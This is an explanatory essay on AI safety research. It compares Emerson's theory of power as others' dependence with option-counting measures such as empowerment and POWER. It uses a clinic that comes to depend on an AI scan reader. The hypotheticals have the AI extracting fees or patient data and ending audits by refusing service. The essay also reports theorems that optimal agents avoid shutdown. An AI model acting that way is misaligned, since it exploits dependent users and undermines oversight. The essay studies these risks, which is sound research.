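# Power from others' dependence, and why AI power measures that count options can miss it

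## What does it mean for power to rest on another's dependence?

Power-dependence theory, from sociology, explains one party's power over another by how much the other depends on it. A lender, for example, has power over a house builder to the extent that the builder needs a loan and cannot easily get one elsewhere. The American sociologist Richard Emerson proposed the theory in 1962, and researchers in social psychology and the study of organisations still start from it. It also bears on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because people who worry that an AI system might acquire too much power need a way to measure how much it has. Several formal measures count what the system itself can do or reach. Applying Emerson's theory means looking at the people who use the system and what they would have left if it stopped working for them.

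### Emerson's definitions

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to the relation between two parties, not to either of them. Sociologists of the time would ask who the powerful people in a town were, rank them, and call the ranking the town's power structure. Emerson objected that the same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another, and that such relations need not form a consistent order. For example, X may dominate Y, and Y dominate Z, while Z dominates X. Saying that X has power is therefore empty unless one also says over whom.

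In Emerson's definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can help A get, and falls with how easily A can get them without B. Emerson described these relationships as direct and inverse proportion, but added that the exact form of the function was an empirical matter and that he could commit himself only to the directions. Any drawbacks of the alternatives also count. An employee who could take a similar job nearby depends less on their present employer than one whose only other offer requires a long commute.

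The power of A over B is then the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A. Since dependence usually runs both ways, there are two equations:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

This power is a potential that shows only when A makes a demand B would rather refuse. Emerson held that it exists even if A never demands anything, though an observer would then see no sign of it in A's behaviour. It also isn't confined to the dealings that produced it. For example, a person who depends on someone for love and respect may follow them into crime. A party's *leverage* is what it could get another to accept because the other depends on it, whether or not it ever tries.

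Emerson offered little evidence. His article ends with one-line results from two experiments, in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and conformed less the more other groups accepted them. Both results fit the definition of dependence, but Emerson called the equation of power with dependence a premise, and it works more like a definition than a finding.

Emerson's *power advantage* is A's power over B minus B's power over A. He illustrated it with invented numbers for a group of five. The group depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, while that member depends on the group at a level of 1 because other groups would gladly take them. This puts the group at a disadvantage of 4. The numbers are reversed for the least valued member. Power can still be present when the advantage is zero. Two people who need each other desperately may be in balance,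 as may two casual friends, but each of the desperate pair can ask a great deal of the other.

Emerson declined to give an operational definition of dependence, meaning a procedure for measuring it, because he wanted the theory to cover lovers, lenders and nations alike. He wrote that "there is no one proper operational definition for a theoretical concept", and added in a footnote that several definitions may serve the same concept without agreeing in the same study. Anyone who writes a formula for dependence, whether in money lost or days of delay, is therefore choosing one definition among several, and citing Emerson will not settle which is right.

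### The third child

In Emerson's main illustration, two children, A and B, are equally keen on playing together and equally good at it, and neither has another playmate. They take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. Suppose A and B each depended on the other at a level of 5, and A's dependence on B now drops to 2. A's power over B is still 5, because B needs A as much as before. B's power over A has fallen to 2, so A has an advantage of 3.

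B has lost power even though B's wishes, skills and single friend are the same as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, with B agreeing more and more often, even if neither child understood why. B can restore the balance by losing interest in play, finding new playmates, giving A more reason to value the friendship, or joining forces with C.

The case is good support for the claim that power is a property of the relation, but weaker support for the suspicion that a count of A's own options would miss A's gain, because A can now play with C and so did gain an option. A harder test would take something away from B and leave A's own situation unchanged. For example, if B had a second friend who moved away, B would depend more on A, and A's power over B would rise.

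In some workplaces, AI now has the third child's role. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which 172 employees in the United States imagined advising a client on a lemonade business. About half had to work with an algorithm's recommendations, and the rest worked alone. Those with the algorithm reported a greater sense of power towards their supervisor, 3.49 compared with 3.28 on a five-point scale. The gap is small, and the scale measures how powerful employees felt, not what they could get a supervisor to accept. In a later survey of 218 employees, the relation was reversed among those whose supervisors did little coaching. If the employee now depends on the algorithm, then by Emerson's equation somebody has also gained power over the employee, but the experiment did not measure that.

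An AI system can keep a complete record of its dealings with a person who will forget most of them. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that this creates an imbalance of power even if the system is benevolent and never exploits the record. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no data. It is also not entirely clear who holds the power, since the stronger party they usually have in mind is the firm that runs the system.

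### Power to and power over

Emerson's theory is about power *over* someone. The word is also used more broadly for power *to*, an ability to bring things about. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both uses in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes treated power as a person's means of getting some future good, but eleven years earlier he had described it as the excess of one man's power above another's. The best-known modern definition of power over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

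Philosophers disagree about how power over relates to power to. Some treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will on others, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the concepts are fundamentally different (*Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Abizadeh takes the broad view and analyses social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite the resistance of others.

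The dispute matters for measurement. Defenders of measures based on ability can reasonably reply that if power over is a kind of power to, a full list of the outcomes A could bring about would include "B accepts worse terms", so the count would include leverage as long as someone thought to list such outcomes. But if Pitkin is right, no such list will be enough.

A forum post, *Three Notions of "Power"*, divides the concept more finely, into dominance, bargaining power and getting what one wants. The Chinese emperor Zhu Di had dominance over the foreign envoys who submitted to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom had plenty of bargaining power but hardly anyone to command, since Instagram, which he co-founded, had 13 employees when it sold for a billion dollars. The farmer Benjamin Jesty got what he wanted when he used cowpox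 to protect his family from smallpox in 1774, the year smallpox killed the king of France. The post guesses that a capable AI system would have little use for dominance and would seek the other two kinds of power. Leverage is closest to bargaining power, but the post treats bargaining power mostly as money, which can be spent anywhere, while leverage over one customer may be useless with the next.

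Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, reports an objection to calling any of this power when the stronger party has done nothing to get it. Brian Barry separated people who do well by exercising power from passive beneficiaries of what others do, and Keith Dowding calls such passive benefits "systematic luck". Abizadeh answers with the example of a mafia godfather whose men carry out his wishes before he speaks, and proposes testing for power by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. John Stuart Mill had power over his wife under Victorian marriage law even though he deplored it. The objection seems to have little force against leverage in any case, because a supplier may get its position through luck but has to act, by making a demand, to use it.

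Power in this sense is not in itself harmful. Abizadeh points out that people can welcome power over them, and Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, similarly notes that people who care for others influence their lives without necessarily dominating them. Pratto also criticizes research on dependence for mostly comparing the two members of a pair and neglecting whether either can meet its own needs. Pratto instead proposes defining power as the possibility of meeting one's goals, given one's own capacities and what the surroundings offer. A researcher using this definition would study the dependent party directly, as well as its standing relative to the other.

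### An agent and a clinic

Much of the formal work on AI power uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definitions. The *agent* is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. A *state* is the situation the environment presents at a given moment, an *action* is what the agent does, and a *reward* is a number the agent receives and tries to maximise over time. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In noughts and crosses, the state is the position on the board, an action is placing a mark, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a policy is a rule for which square to take in every position.

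In this vocabulary, other people are part of the environment. The modeller can include what is available to them in the description of the state, but doesn't have to.

Suppose a clinic needs 100 scans read every day. An AI system, A, does this work, which is worth 10 to the clinic. A rival supplier, B, would give it 9. Here the clinic, not B, is the dependent party. The clinic's own staff can read 60 scans a day, which is worth 6. If nobody reads the scans, the clinic gets 0. Then B leaves the market, and later the staff lose the skill to read scans.

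| Stage | Who can read scans | Most the clinic can get without A | What A can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and the staff | 9 | serve or refuse |
| 2 | A and the staff | 6 | serve or refuse |
| 3 | A only | 0 | serve or refuse |

A is the agent, and the three stages are states. A has the same two actions in each state and may follow the same policy throughout, such as serving every day. It gains no tools or knowledge, and it can read no more scans at stage 3 than at stage 1. It need not have played any part in B's departure or the staff's loss of skill. As long as A serves, the clinic receives its 10 every day, and the manager could not tell from the daily results that anything had changed.

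The clinic wants its scans read as much as ever, but it has twice become harder to get them read without A. In Emerson's terms, the clinic's dependence on A has therefore risen, and A's power over it has risen equally. If A needs the clinic exactly as much as before, A's power advantage has grown by the same amount. Would a number computed only from A's own abilities differ between stage 1 and stage 3?

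## What do the standard AI measures of power count?

Whether such a number differs between the stages depends on what it counts. Research on AI power often uses four measures: reachability, attainable utility, POWER and empowerment. All four are *option-counting measures*, which a researcher computes from the outcomes or goals the agent itself can reach. They differ in what counts as an option and how much weight each option gets.

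A robot in a building with three rooms can illustrate how the standard measures work. From the hall, the robot can stay where it is, go to the kitchen or go to the cellar. From the kitchen, it can stay or go back to the hall. The cellar door locks behind it, so once in the cellar it can only stay there. Every move takes one step and always succeeds.

### Reachability and attainable utility

*Reachability* measures whether, and how soon, an agent can get to a given state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

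reachability of y from x = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here x is the current state, y is the target, π is a policy, and N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. E is the expected value, the average over chance outcomes, and "max" means the agent follows the best policy available. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later arrivals count for less.

If γ is 1/2, the kitchen has a reachability of 1/2 from the hall, one step away, and the cellar has a reachability of 1/4 from the kitchen, two steps away. The kitchen's reachability from the cellar is 0, because the robot will never arrive. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and a place's reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

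*Attainable utility* is how well an agent could do on one given goal from its present state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the term for what reinforcement learning calls the optimal value of a reward function:

V(s) = max over π of E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …]

The reward function r gives a number to each state. The present state s is s₀, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow under policy π. Suppose the goal is to be in the kitchen, with a reward of 1 for every step spent there. A robot already in the kitchen can collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2. From the hall it can collect 1, and from the cellar 0.

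Reachability is nearly a special case of attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the two formulas agree when one state has a reward of 1, every other state has a reward of 0, and the agent can collect the reward only once. Attainable utility also covers goals other than reaching one state, such as keeping a floor clean.

Neither number is a general measure of power, because each depends on a target the researcher picked. For example, the cellar is the worst room for a robot trying to reach the kitchen, but it is ideal for a robot whose goal is to be in the cellar.

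### POWER

One way round this is to average over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view they take from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − r(s)]

The average E also runs over reward functions r, which the researcher draws from some probability distribution. For each r, V(s) is the attainable utility of the present state s. The formula subtracts r(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

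Suppose the reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot in the cellar can collect only the cellar's reward, which averages 1/2, so the cellar's POWER is 1/2. A robot in the hall can go straight to the best of the three rooms and stay there. The highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the hall's POWER is 3/4. The kitchen's POWER is 0.70 when γ is 1/2, slightly below the hall's because the cellar is two steps from the kitchen. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and the kitchen's POWER approaches the hall's.

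The formula assumes that the agent always follows the best policy. This oddly implies that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five final states but is very unlikely to discover how to reach two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it learns to reach all five. On this version, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

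### Empowerment

*Empowerment* does without goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it by treating an agent's actions as signals that travel through the environment to the agent's own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into its future observations:

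empowerment = max over p of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action, S is what the agent observes afterwards, and p gives the probability of each action. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information.

A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit, because the user can choose between on and off. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the user does, the switch gives 0 bits, even though the lamp still turns on and off. If the lamp does the opposite of what the user chose 11% of the time, the switch gives about half a bit.

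The maximum is over every possible p, regardless of what the agent tends to do. Empowerment is therefore a potential, as power is in Emerson's theory. An agent that never uses its options scores the same as one that does.

The formula is simpler in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty, so H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is largest when the agent makes every observation it can bring about equally likely. The formula then gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. Over one step, the robot in the hall can reach three rooms, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In the kitchen it has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and in the cellar it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

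Researchers often let the agent make several moves before they count the possible outcomes. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues first used as an illustration, the agent can move in four directions or stay still, which gives 3,125 sequences of five moves. Many of these end on the same square, so on open ground the agent can reach only 61 different squares, or 5.9 bits. Walls reduce the number.

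With γ at 1/2, the three rooms score as follows.

| Measure | Hall | Kitchen | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of the kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, for being in the kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| POWER | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment over one step (bits) | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment over two steps (bits) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues think POWER is the better measure for the kind of environment they study, and they give small examples in which empowerment behaves oddly. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the researcher looks an odd or an even number of steps ahead, so it never settles on one value as that number grows. The same would happen with a ferry that has to cross every day between an island with one dock and a mainland with four. Starting from the island, its empowerment is 2 bits over an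 odd number of days, because it could end up at any of the four docks, and 0 bits over an even number, because it can only be back at the island. Its POWER, with random rewards as before, settles at 0.65 as γ approaches 1, halfway between the island's average reward, 0.5, and the average for the best of the four docks, 0.8.

Another of their examples is about choices along the way. A traveller will have lunch in one of two towns and then settle in one of two others. If each lunch town has a road to only one of the places to settle, the choice of lunch decides where the traveller settles. If each has roads to both, the traveller can choose the best of each independently. Empowerment is 1 bit either way, however far ahead it is measured, because there are always exactly two places where the traveller could be. When γ is 1/2, POWER is 0.62 with the limited roads and 0.67 with the full set.

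Turner and colleagues accept that researchers could repair empowerment by counting whole journeys instead of end points. The traveller would then have 1 bit with the limited roads and 2 bits with the full set. But this repair doesn't solve a further problem, which Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, using a version of empowerment that counts journeys.

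In one example, a robot chooses what a person will be able to do over the next three steps. The person has one of four goals. The robot can let the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, but block the goals. The person then has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach whichever goal they have. Only 13 paths are then possible, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A robot trying to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore enable the switches and block the goals.

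Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed that example to make the two measures disagree. They also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. In each environment, they ranked the states by empowerment and by how attainable the goals were. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The measures are clearly related, but a researcher could not safely substitute one for the other.

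The switchboard would also get a high POWER score if a researcher averaged over rewards for every possible arrangement of the switches. The goal-based score avoids this problem because whoever draws up the list of goals leaves the switches out.

Empowerment also depends on the researcher's choices. Turner and colleagues criticize it in *Conservative Agency* as too sensitive to how actions are encoded. For example, if a robot's designers split each move into two commands, the robot can reach fewer places in five commands, although it is as mobile as before.

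### Which goals, and Tarsney's alternative

POWER can change a great deal with the distribution over goals. If the only possible goal were to be in the cellar, the cellar's POWER would rise from 0.5 to 1, equal to the hall's, while the kitchen's would fall to 0.5. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, and prove that under certain conditions a comparison holds for most of the shuffles.

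Critics doubt that we can learn much about real systems from theorems of this kind, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to them. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a real system's goals are not chosen at random. This is a fair objection to predictions of what an AI system will do. It matters less for judging what a system could do, though someone still has to decide which goals count.

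Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines more power without any distribution over goals. The definition uses lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes, such as a 70% chance of ending up in the kitchen and a 30% chance of the cellar. If L(T) is the set of lotteries that an agent can obtain in situation T, then T gives at least as much power as another situation U when

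L(U) ⊆ L(T)

T gives at least as much power as U if anything the agent could bring about in U, it could also bring about in T with the same probability. If T also offers a lottery that U does not, it gives strictly more power. Given at least two steps, the robot can reach any room from either the hall or the kitchen, and by randomising it can end up in the three rooms with any probabilities it chooses. From the cellar, it can only end up in the cellar. So the hall and the kitchen give equal power, and both give more than the cellar.

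Tarsney also considers three variations. A stricter one requires T to improve on U in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, so that L(U) lies inside L(T) without touching its boundary. The other two repeat the original test and the stricter one but allow the researcher to relabel the outcomes. Under relabelling, an agent that can choose between the hall and the kitchen has as much power as one that can choose between the kitchen and the cellar.

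The drawback is that many situations cannot be ranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable for any notion of power meant to predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes does better in the first situation, where it succeeds for certain instead of with probability 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where it succeeds with probability 3/5 instead of 1/2.

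POWER would rank situations by giving each a number, but the ranking would depend partly on the assumed goals. Tarsney's definition shows when the ranking depends on them. It also drops the assumption that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time, but it can't measure how much more power one situation gives than another.

### What the measures are for

Researchers developed these measures for different purposes. Empowerment came out of work on intrinsic motivation, the drives that let an animal or robot act sensibly when it has no particular task. Salge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would like to own even when they have no bottle to open. Keeping options open may be good preparation for whatever comes next.

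*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) separates two further purposes for these measures. Attainable utility and reachability are used to limit an agent's side effects. For example, a designer can discourage a robot from breaking a vase as it carries a box across a room by penalising changes in what the robot could later reach or achieve. POWER is used to prove theorems about when agents would seek power. The main results give conditions under which most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. These results are not true by definition, because the best action can lead to less POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is the best choice with probability 2/3, because going for more POWER would be a detour.

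Nobody proposed any of the four measures as a theory of social power, so it would be unfair to criticize them just for leaving out what Emerson described. The criticism applies when people use them as general measures of an AI system's power. There is some reason to expect that use, because empowerment's inventors wanted it to be universal. According to Salge and colleagues, they gave money in a bank account and social status among chimpanzees as examples of what it could cover. They also wanted it to be local, so that an agent could compute its own empowerment without knowing the whole system. For a theory of dependence, these two aims are awkward to combine, because status depends on how others respond and what alternatives they have.

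*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes empowerment as a general measure for agents built on language models, and suggests using it to detect agents that gain more access than intended. The paper estimates a variant based on what the agent actually does. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page to reach a shopping website's administration panel. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, but the estimate can be.) The measure detected a real gain in power, of a kind that matters for safety, without anyone having to list the login as something to watch for.

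Song and colleagues also name two limits of empowerment. It does not capture how good the options are, and one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. It also misses indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do. The job offer in their example is also an alternative in Emerson's sense.

### One agent and its environment

In each of these measures, the researcher scores one agent and treats everyone else as part of that agent's environment. Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* describes other agents, such as humans, as "implicitly present in the environment". The same is true when the scored agent is a person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a person's empowerment by averaging over what the robot might do and treating the result as a fact about the person's environment.

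Other people can still affect the score. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. Tarsney's definition can count other people's compliance among an agent's options, as long as the description of the situation includes their responses. The result is the same whether they comply out of politeness or because they have nowhere else to go.

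In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the two measures used to limit side effects quantify what an agent's actions rule out "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". They propose applying a similar formula to the people around the AI system, by estimating how likely each person would be to attain each of many possible goals.

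Turner and colleagues likewise say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will tend to disempower others. Their formula has no term for what others have left. In the clinic example, it would treat the rival supplier and the staff who can read scans as parts of A's environment, like the doors in the robot's building. Losing them would change A's score only if it changed what A could reach or achieve.

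## Can an AI system gain leverage while its own options stay the same?

In the clinic example, A can bring about two outcomes on any day, one by serving and one by refusing, so its empowerment over one day is log₂ 2 = 1 bit at every stage. Its POWER doesn't change either. If the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, or 2/3 for two outcomes. Because A can repeat its choice every day, its POWER is 2/3 whatever the discount factor.

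Meanwhile the clinic comes to need A much more. Its *fallback*, the best alternative that remains if A stops cooperating, is worth 9 at stage 1, 6 at stage 2 and 0 at stage 3. Its *withdrawal loss*, what it gets with A's cooperation minus what it gets from its fallback, rises from 1 to 4 to 10. If withdrawal loss is a reasonable stand-in for dependence, A's leverage has grown a great deal while its empowerment and POWER have not changed.

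Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't help. A modeller could record what happens when A refuses: B reads the scans at stage 1, the staff read some of them at stage 2, and nobody reads them at stage 3. A still has two outcomes at each stage. Tarsney's definition, which compares the sets of lotteries an agent can obtain, could not rank the stages because each has an outcome the others lack. If the modeller relabels the outcomes, the three stages give A equal power.

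Measures with a specific target can detect this increase in leverage. A cannot reach the state in which nobody reads any scans until stage 3. If an agent's goal were to maximize the clinic's loss, its attainable utility per day would be 1, 4 and 10 at the three stages, the same as the withdrawal loss. But a modeller would choose such a target only after suspecting that the clinic was at risk.

Dependence can also grow while the clinic keeps every supplier it had. Suppose that at stage 2 an outbreak makes each scan twice as valuable. A's service is now worth 20 and the staff's work 12, so the withdrawal loss doubles from 4 to 8. The clinic has more at stake, and under Emerson's definition, dependence rises with the stakes as well as with the lack of alternatives.

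Or suppose that at stage 1 a software change makes the clinic's old records unreadable to every supplier except A. B is still in the market, but without earlier scans for comparison its work is worth 7 instead of 9, and the withdrawal loss rises from 1 to 3. Dorri and Zwick describe a similar effect with AI systems that remember their users. People who cannot take their history to another provider depend more on the one they have. In both variants, A still has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 2/3.

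### Adding demands

A defender of the measures can reply that the modeller gave A too few options. A's leverage is what it could get the clinic to accept, and so far A has had no way to ask for anything.

Suppose A can also offer to serve the clinic only if it accepts a demand, such as a higher fee or access to patient data. The clinic's loss from accepting can be any whole number from 1 to 9. The clinic accepts if this loss is smaller than its withdrawal loss, because it is then still better off than with its fallback. If it rejects the demand, A does not serve it, and the result is the same as if A had refused outright.

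At stage 1 the clinic rejects every demand, so A can still bring about only two outcomes: no service and unconditional service. At stage 2 the clinic accepts demands that cost 1, 2 or 3, so A can bring about five outcomes. At stage 3 it accepts all nine demands, which raises the total to eleven.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal loss | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| **Serve or refuse only** | | | |
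| Outcomes A can bring about | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **With demands** | | | |
| Outcomes A can bring about | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 5/6 | 11/12 |

A has the same eleven actions at every stage: it can refuse, serve unconditionally or make one of nine demands. If options are actions, then A has gained leverage while its options stayed the same. But if they are the outcomes A can bring about, its options have grown along with its leverage. Empowerment and POWER both depend on outcomes, so the reply is correct about the measures as their inventors defined them.

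The size of the increase depends on how finely the modeller divides the demands. If demands can vary in steps of 0.01, A can bring about 101 outcomes at stage 1, 401 at stage 2 and 1,001 at stage 3. Its POWER rises only from 0.990 to 0.999, because the best of a hundred random rewards is already close to 1. Empowerment rises from 6.7 to 8.6 to 10.0 bits, and every doubling of the withdrawal loss adds about one bit. Independent random rewards are also an odd assumption, since an agent that likes a fee of 3.01 will probably like a fee of 3.02 about as much. If A's goal is to extract as much as possible from the clinic, its attainable utility per day is the largest demand the clinic will accept, which is 0, 3 and 9 at the three stages when demands are whole numbers.

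A system that can only serve or refuse can still have leverage, even though it cannot ask for anything, and the original scores of 1 bit and 2/3 can miss it. A strike is also a refusal to work, and it can get results. Suppose the clinic audits A once a week, each audit is worth 5 to the clinic, and A refuses to serve on the day after every audit. The clinic loses 1 from each refusal at stage 1 and 4 at stage 2, which is less than the audit is worth, so it keeps auditing. At stage 3 it loses 10, and once it has noticed the pattern it would do better to give up the audits. A can then end the audits using only its original two actions. A measure with a one-day horizon would miss this, but one with a horizon of several weeks would include it if the model covered the clinic's reaction.

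*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives formal support for the reply, using a model of an AI system that can only give advice. In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman proves that the range of outcomes the system can bring about never shrinks as ε grows, provided that the system can recommend anything the person could do. So a measure that never scores a smaller range above a larger one cannot fall, and Oberman counts both POWER and empowerment among such measures. The value that the person can guarantee, whatever the system says, never rises as ε grows.

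Suppose a driver would turn left at a junction without advice, and a system can recommend left or right. If the driver always ignores the advice, the system has 0 bits of empowerment over the turn. It has 0.11 bits if the driver follows the advice 20% of the time, 0.32 bits if they follow it half the time, and 1 bit if they always follow it. The system has the same two messages in every case. If the driver follows the advice with probability ε and wants to go left, they can guarantee only a 1 − ε chance of doing so, which is 80% when ε is 20% and 50% when ε is 50%.

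This only partly covers the clinic's situation. A driver may almost always follow the advice and still have a good map in the glove compartment, so a high ε does not necessarily mean that the driver depends much on the advice in Emerson's sense. Oberman also holds the person's unaided ability fixed, and lists this as a limitation because skills fade with disuse. The clinic reached stage 3 by losing this kind of skill.

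### What the fuller count requires

The count in the table rises only if the modeller treats all rejected demands as one outcome. If the state recorded each rejected demand separately, "A asked for 7 and the clinic said no" would be a different outcome from "A asked for 8 and the clinic said no". A would then have eleven outcomes, or 3.46 bits, at every stage, and the increase would disappear.

The outcomes available to A also depend on the clinic's rule for accepting demands. If the clinic would reject every demand on principle, A has only two outcomes even at stage 3. Keeping to that principle would leave the clinic with 0, when it could have accepted a demand, lost 1 and kept 9. Some people would still refuse, and how many is an empirical question.

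If A has served unconditionally for years, the clinic's past behaviour may not show how it would respond to a demand, because nobody has seen it face one. Heitzig and Potham have a similar problem with their measure of human power, which takes a model of human behaviour as given. That model can include how people adapt to what the AI system has done so far, but a modeller would need other evidence about how people would react to conduct they have never encountered.

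Extending empowerment to several agents doesn't automatically account for such responses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) computes a score for each member of a group by treating that member's actions as the signal and everyone else's as noise. This may be sensible for agents that get in each other's way, but the clinic's answer to a demand isn't noise, because it depends on what A asks for and what else the clinic could do.

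Even with a complete model, the result is a single number about A. A system that could refuse to work, or deliver its results in any of ten file formats, would also have eleven outcomes and 3.46 bits, even if nobody depended on it. If A served two clinics, one at stage 1 and the other at stage 3, it could bring about 2 × 11 = 22 combinations, or 4.46 bits, and its score would be the same if the clinics swapped stages. So the score doesn't show who A has power over, and Emerson thought that talk of power was empty unless it specified this.

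A clinic manager also can't tell from the score why it rose. The reason matters because the manager could respond to a lost supplier by finding another one, or to a lost skill by retraining the staff, but neither would help much if the score had risen because A had acquired new tools.

One possible fix is to score the clinic too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does something similar in simulated grids, estimating the empowerment of an assistant, the user it is supposed to help and a bystander as the assistant trains. As long as A is willing to serve, the clinic at stage 1 can choose between A, B, its staff and nobody, which gives it 2 bits. It has 1.58 bits at stage 2 and 1 bit at stage 3, so the count falls as the clinic loses alternatives. But the count doesn't change with the outbreak, which doubles the withdrawal loss and leaves the clinic with the same three choices.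 The count would also have fallen from 2 to 1.58 bits if the clinic had lost A and kept B, although the clinic would then not depend on A at all.

The original criticism of option-counting measures therefore holds only in a weaker form. These measures register dependence if the model includes people's responses and allows A to make conditional demands, or to act over time in a way that has the same effect. They miss any leverage that the modeller leaves out, and they don't show whom A has power over or why that power has grown.

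I think defenders are right that any measure gives wrong answers when the model is incomplete, and that the fault is then the modeller's, but some measures make the omission easier than others. To compute the clinic's withdrawal loss, a modeller has to ask who else could read its scans, but computing A's empowerment doesn't require this.

### POWER for several players

If the total amount of power were fixed, so that people could gain it only by taking it from one another, a modeller might be able to infer the clinic's loss from A's gain, or the other way round. A theorem of this kind holds for a special class of games.

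It comes from midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. (These are the forum names of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner.) In their games, each player receives a goal at random, and then all the players choose their actions independently. The POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here t is the player's goal, a is an action, and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The function f gives the reward the player can expect, and E is the average over the goals the player might have received. POWER is therefore how well a player could do, on average, if everyone else kept their current strategies. In an example about a team project, your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage everything you try.

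In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, however the game goes. Midco and TurnTrout prove that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof is short:

sum of POWER = sum of E[reward from each player's best action]

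≥ sum of E[reward from each player's actual strategy]

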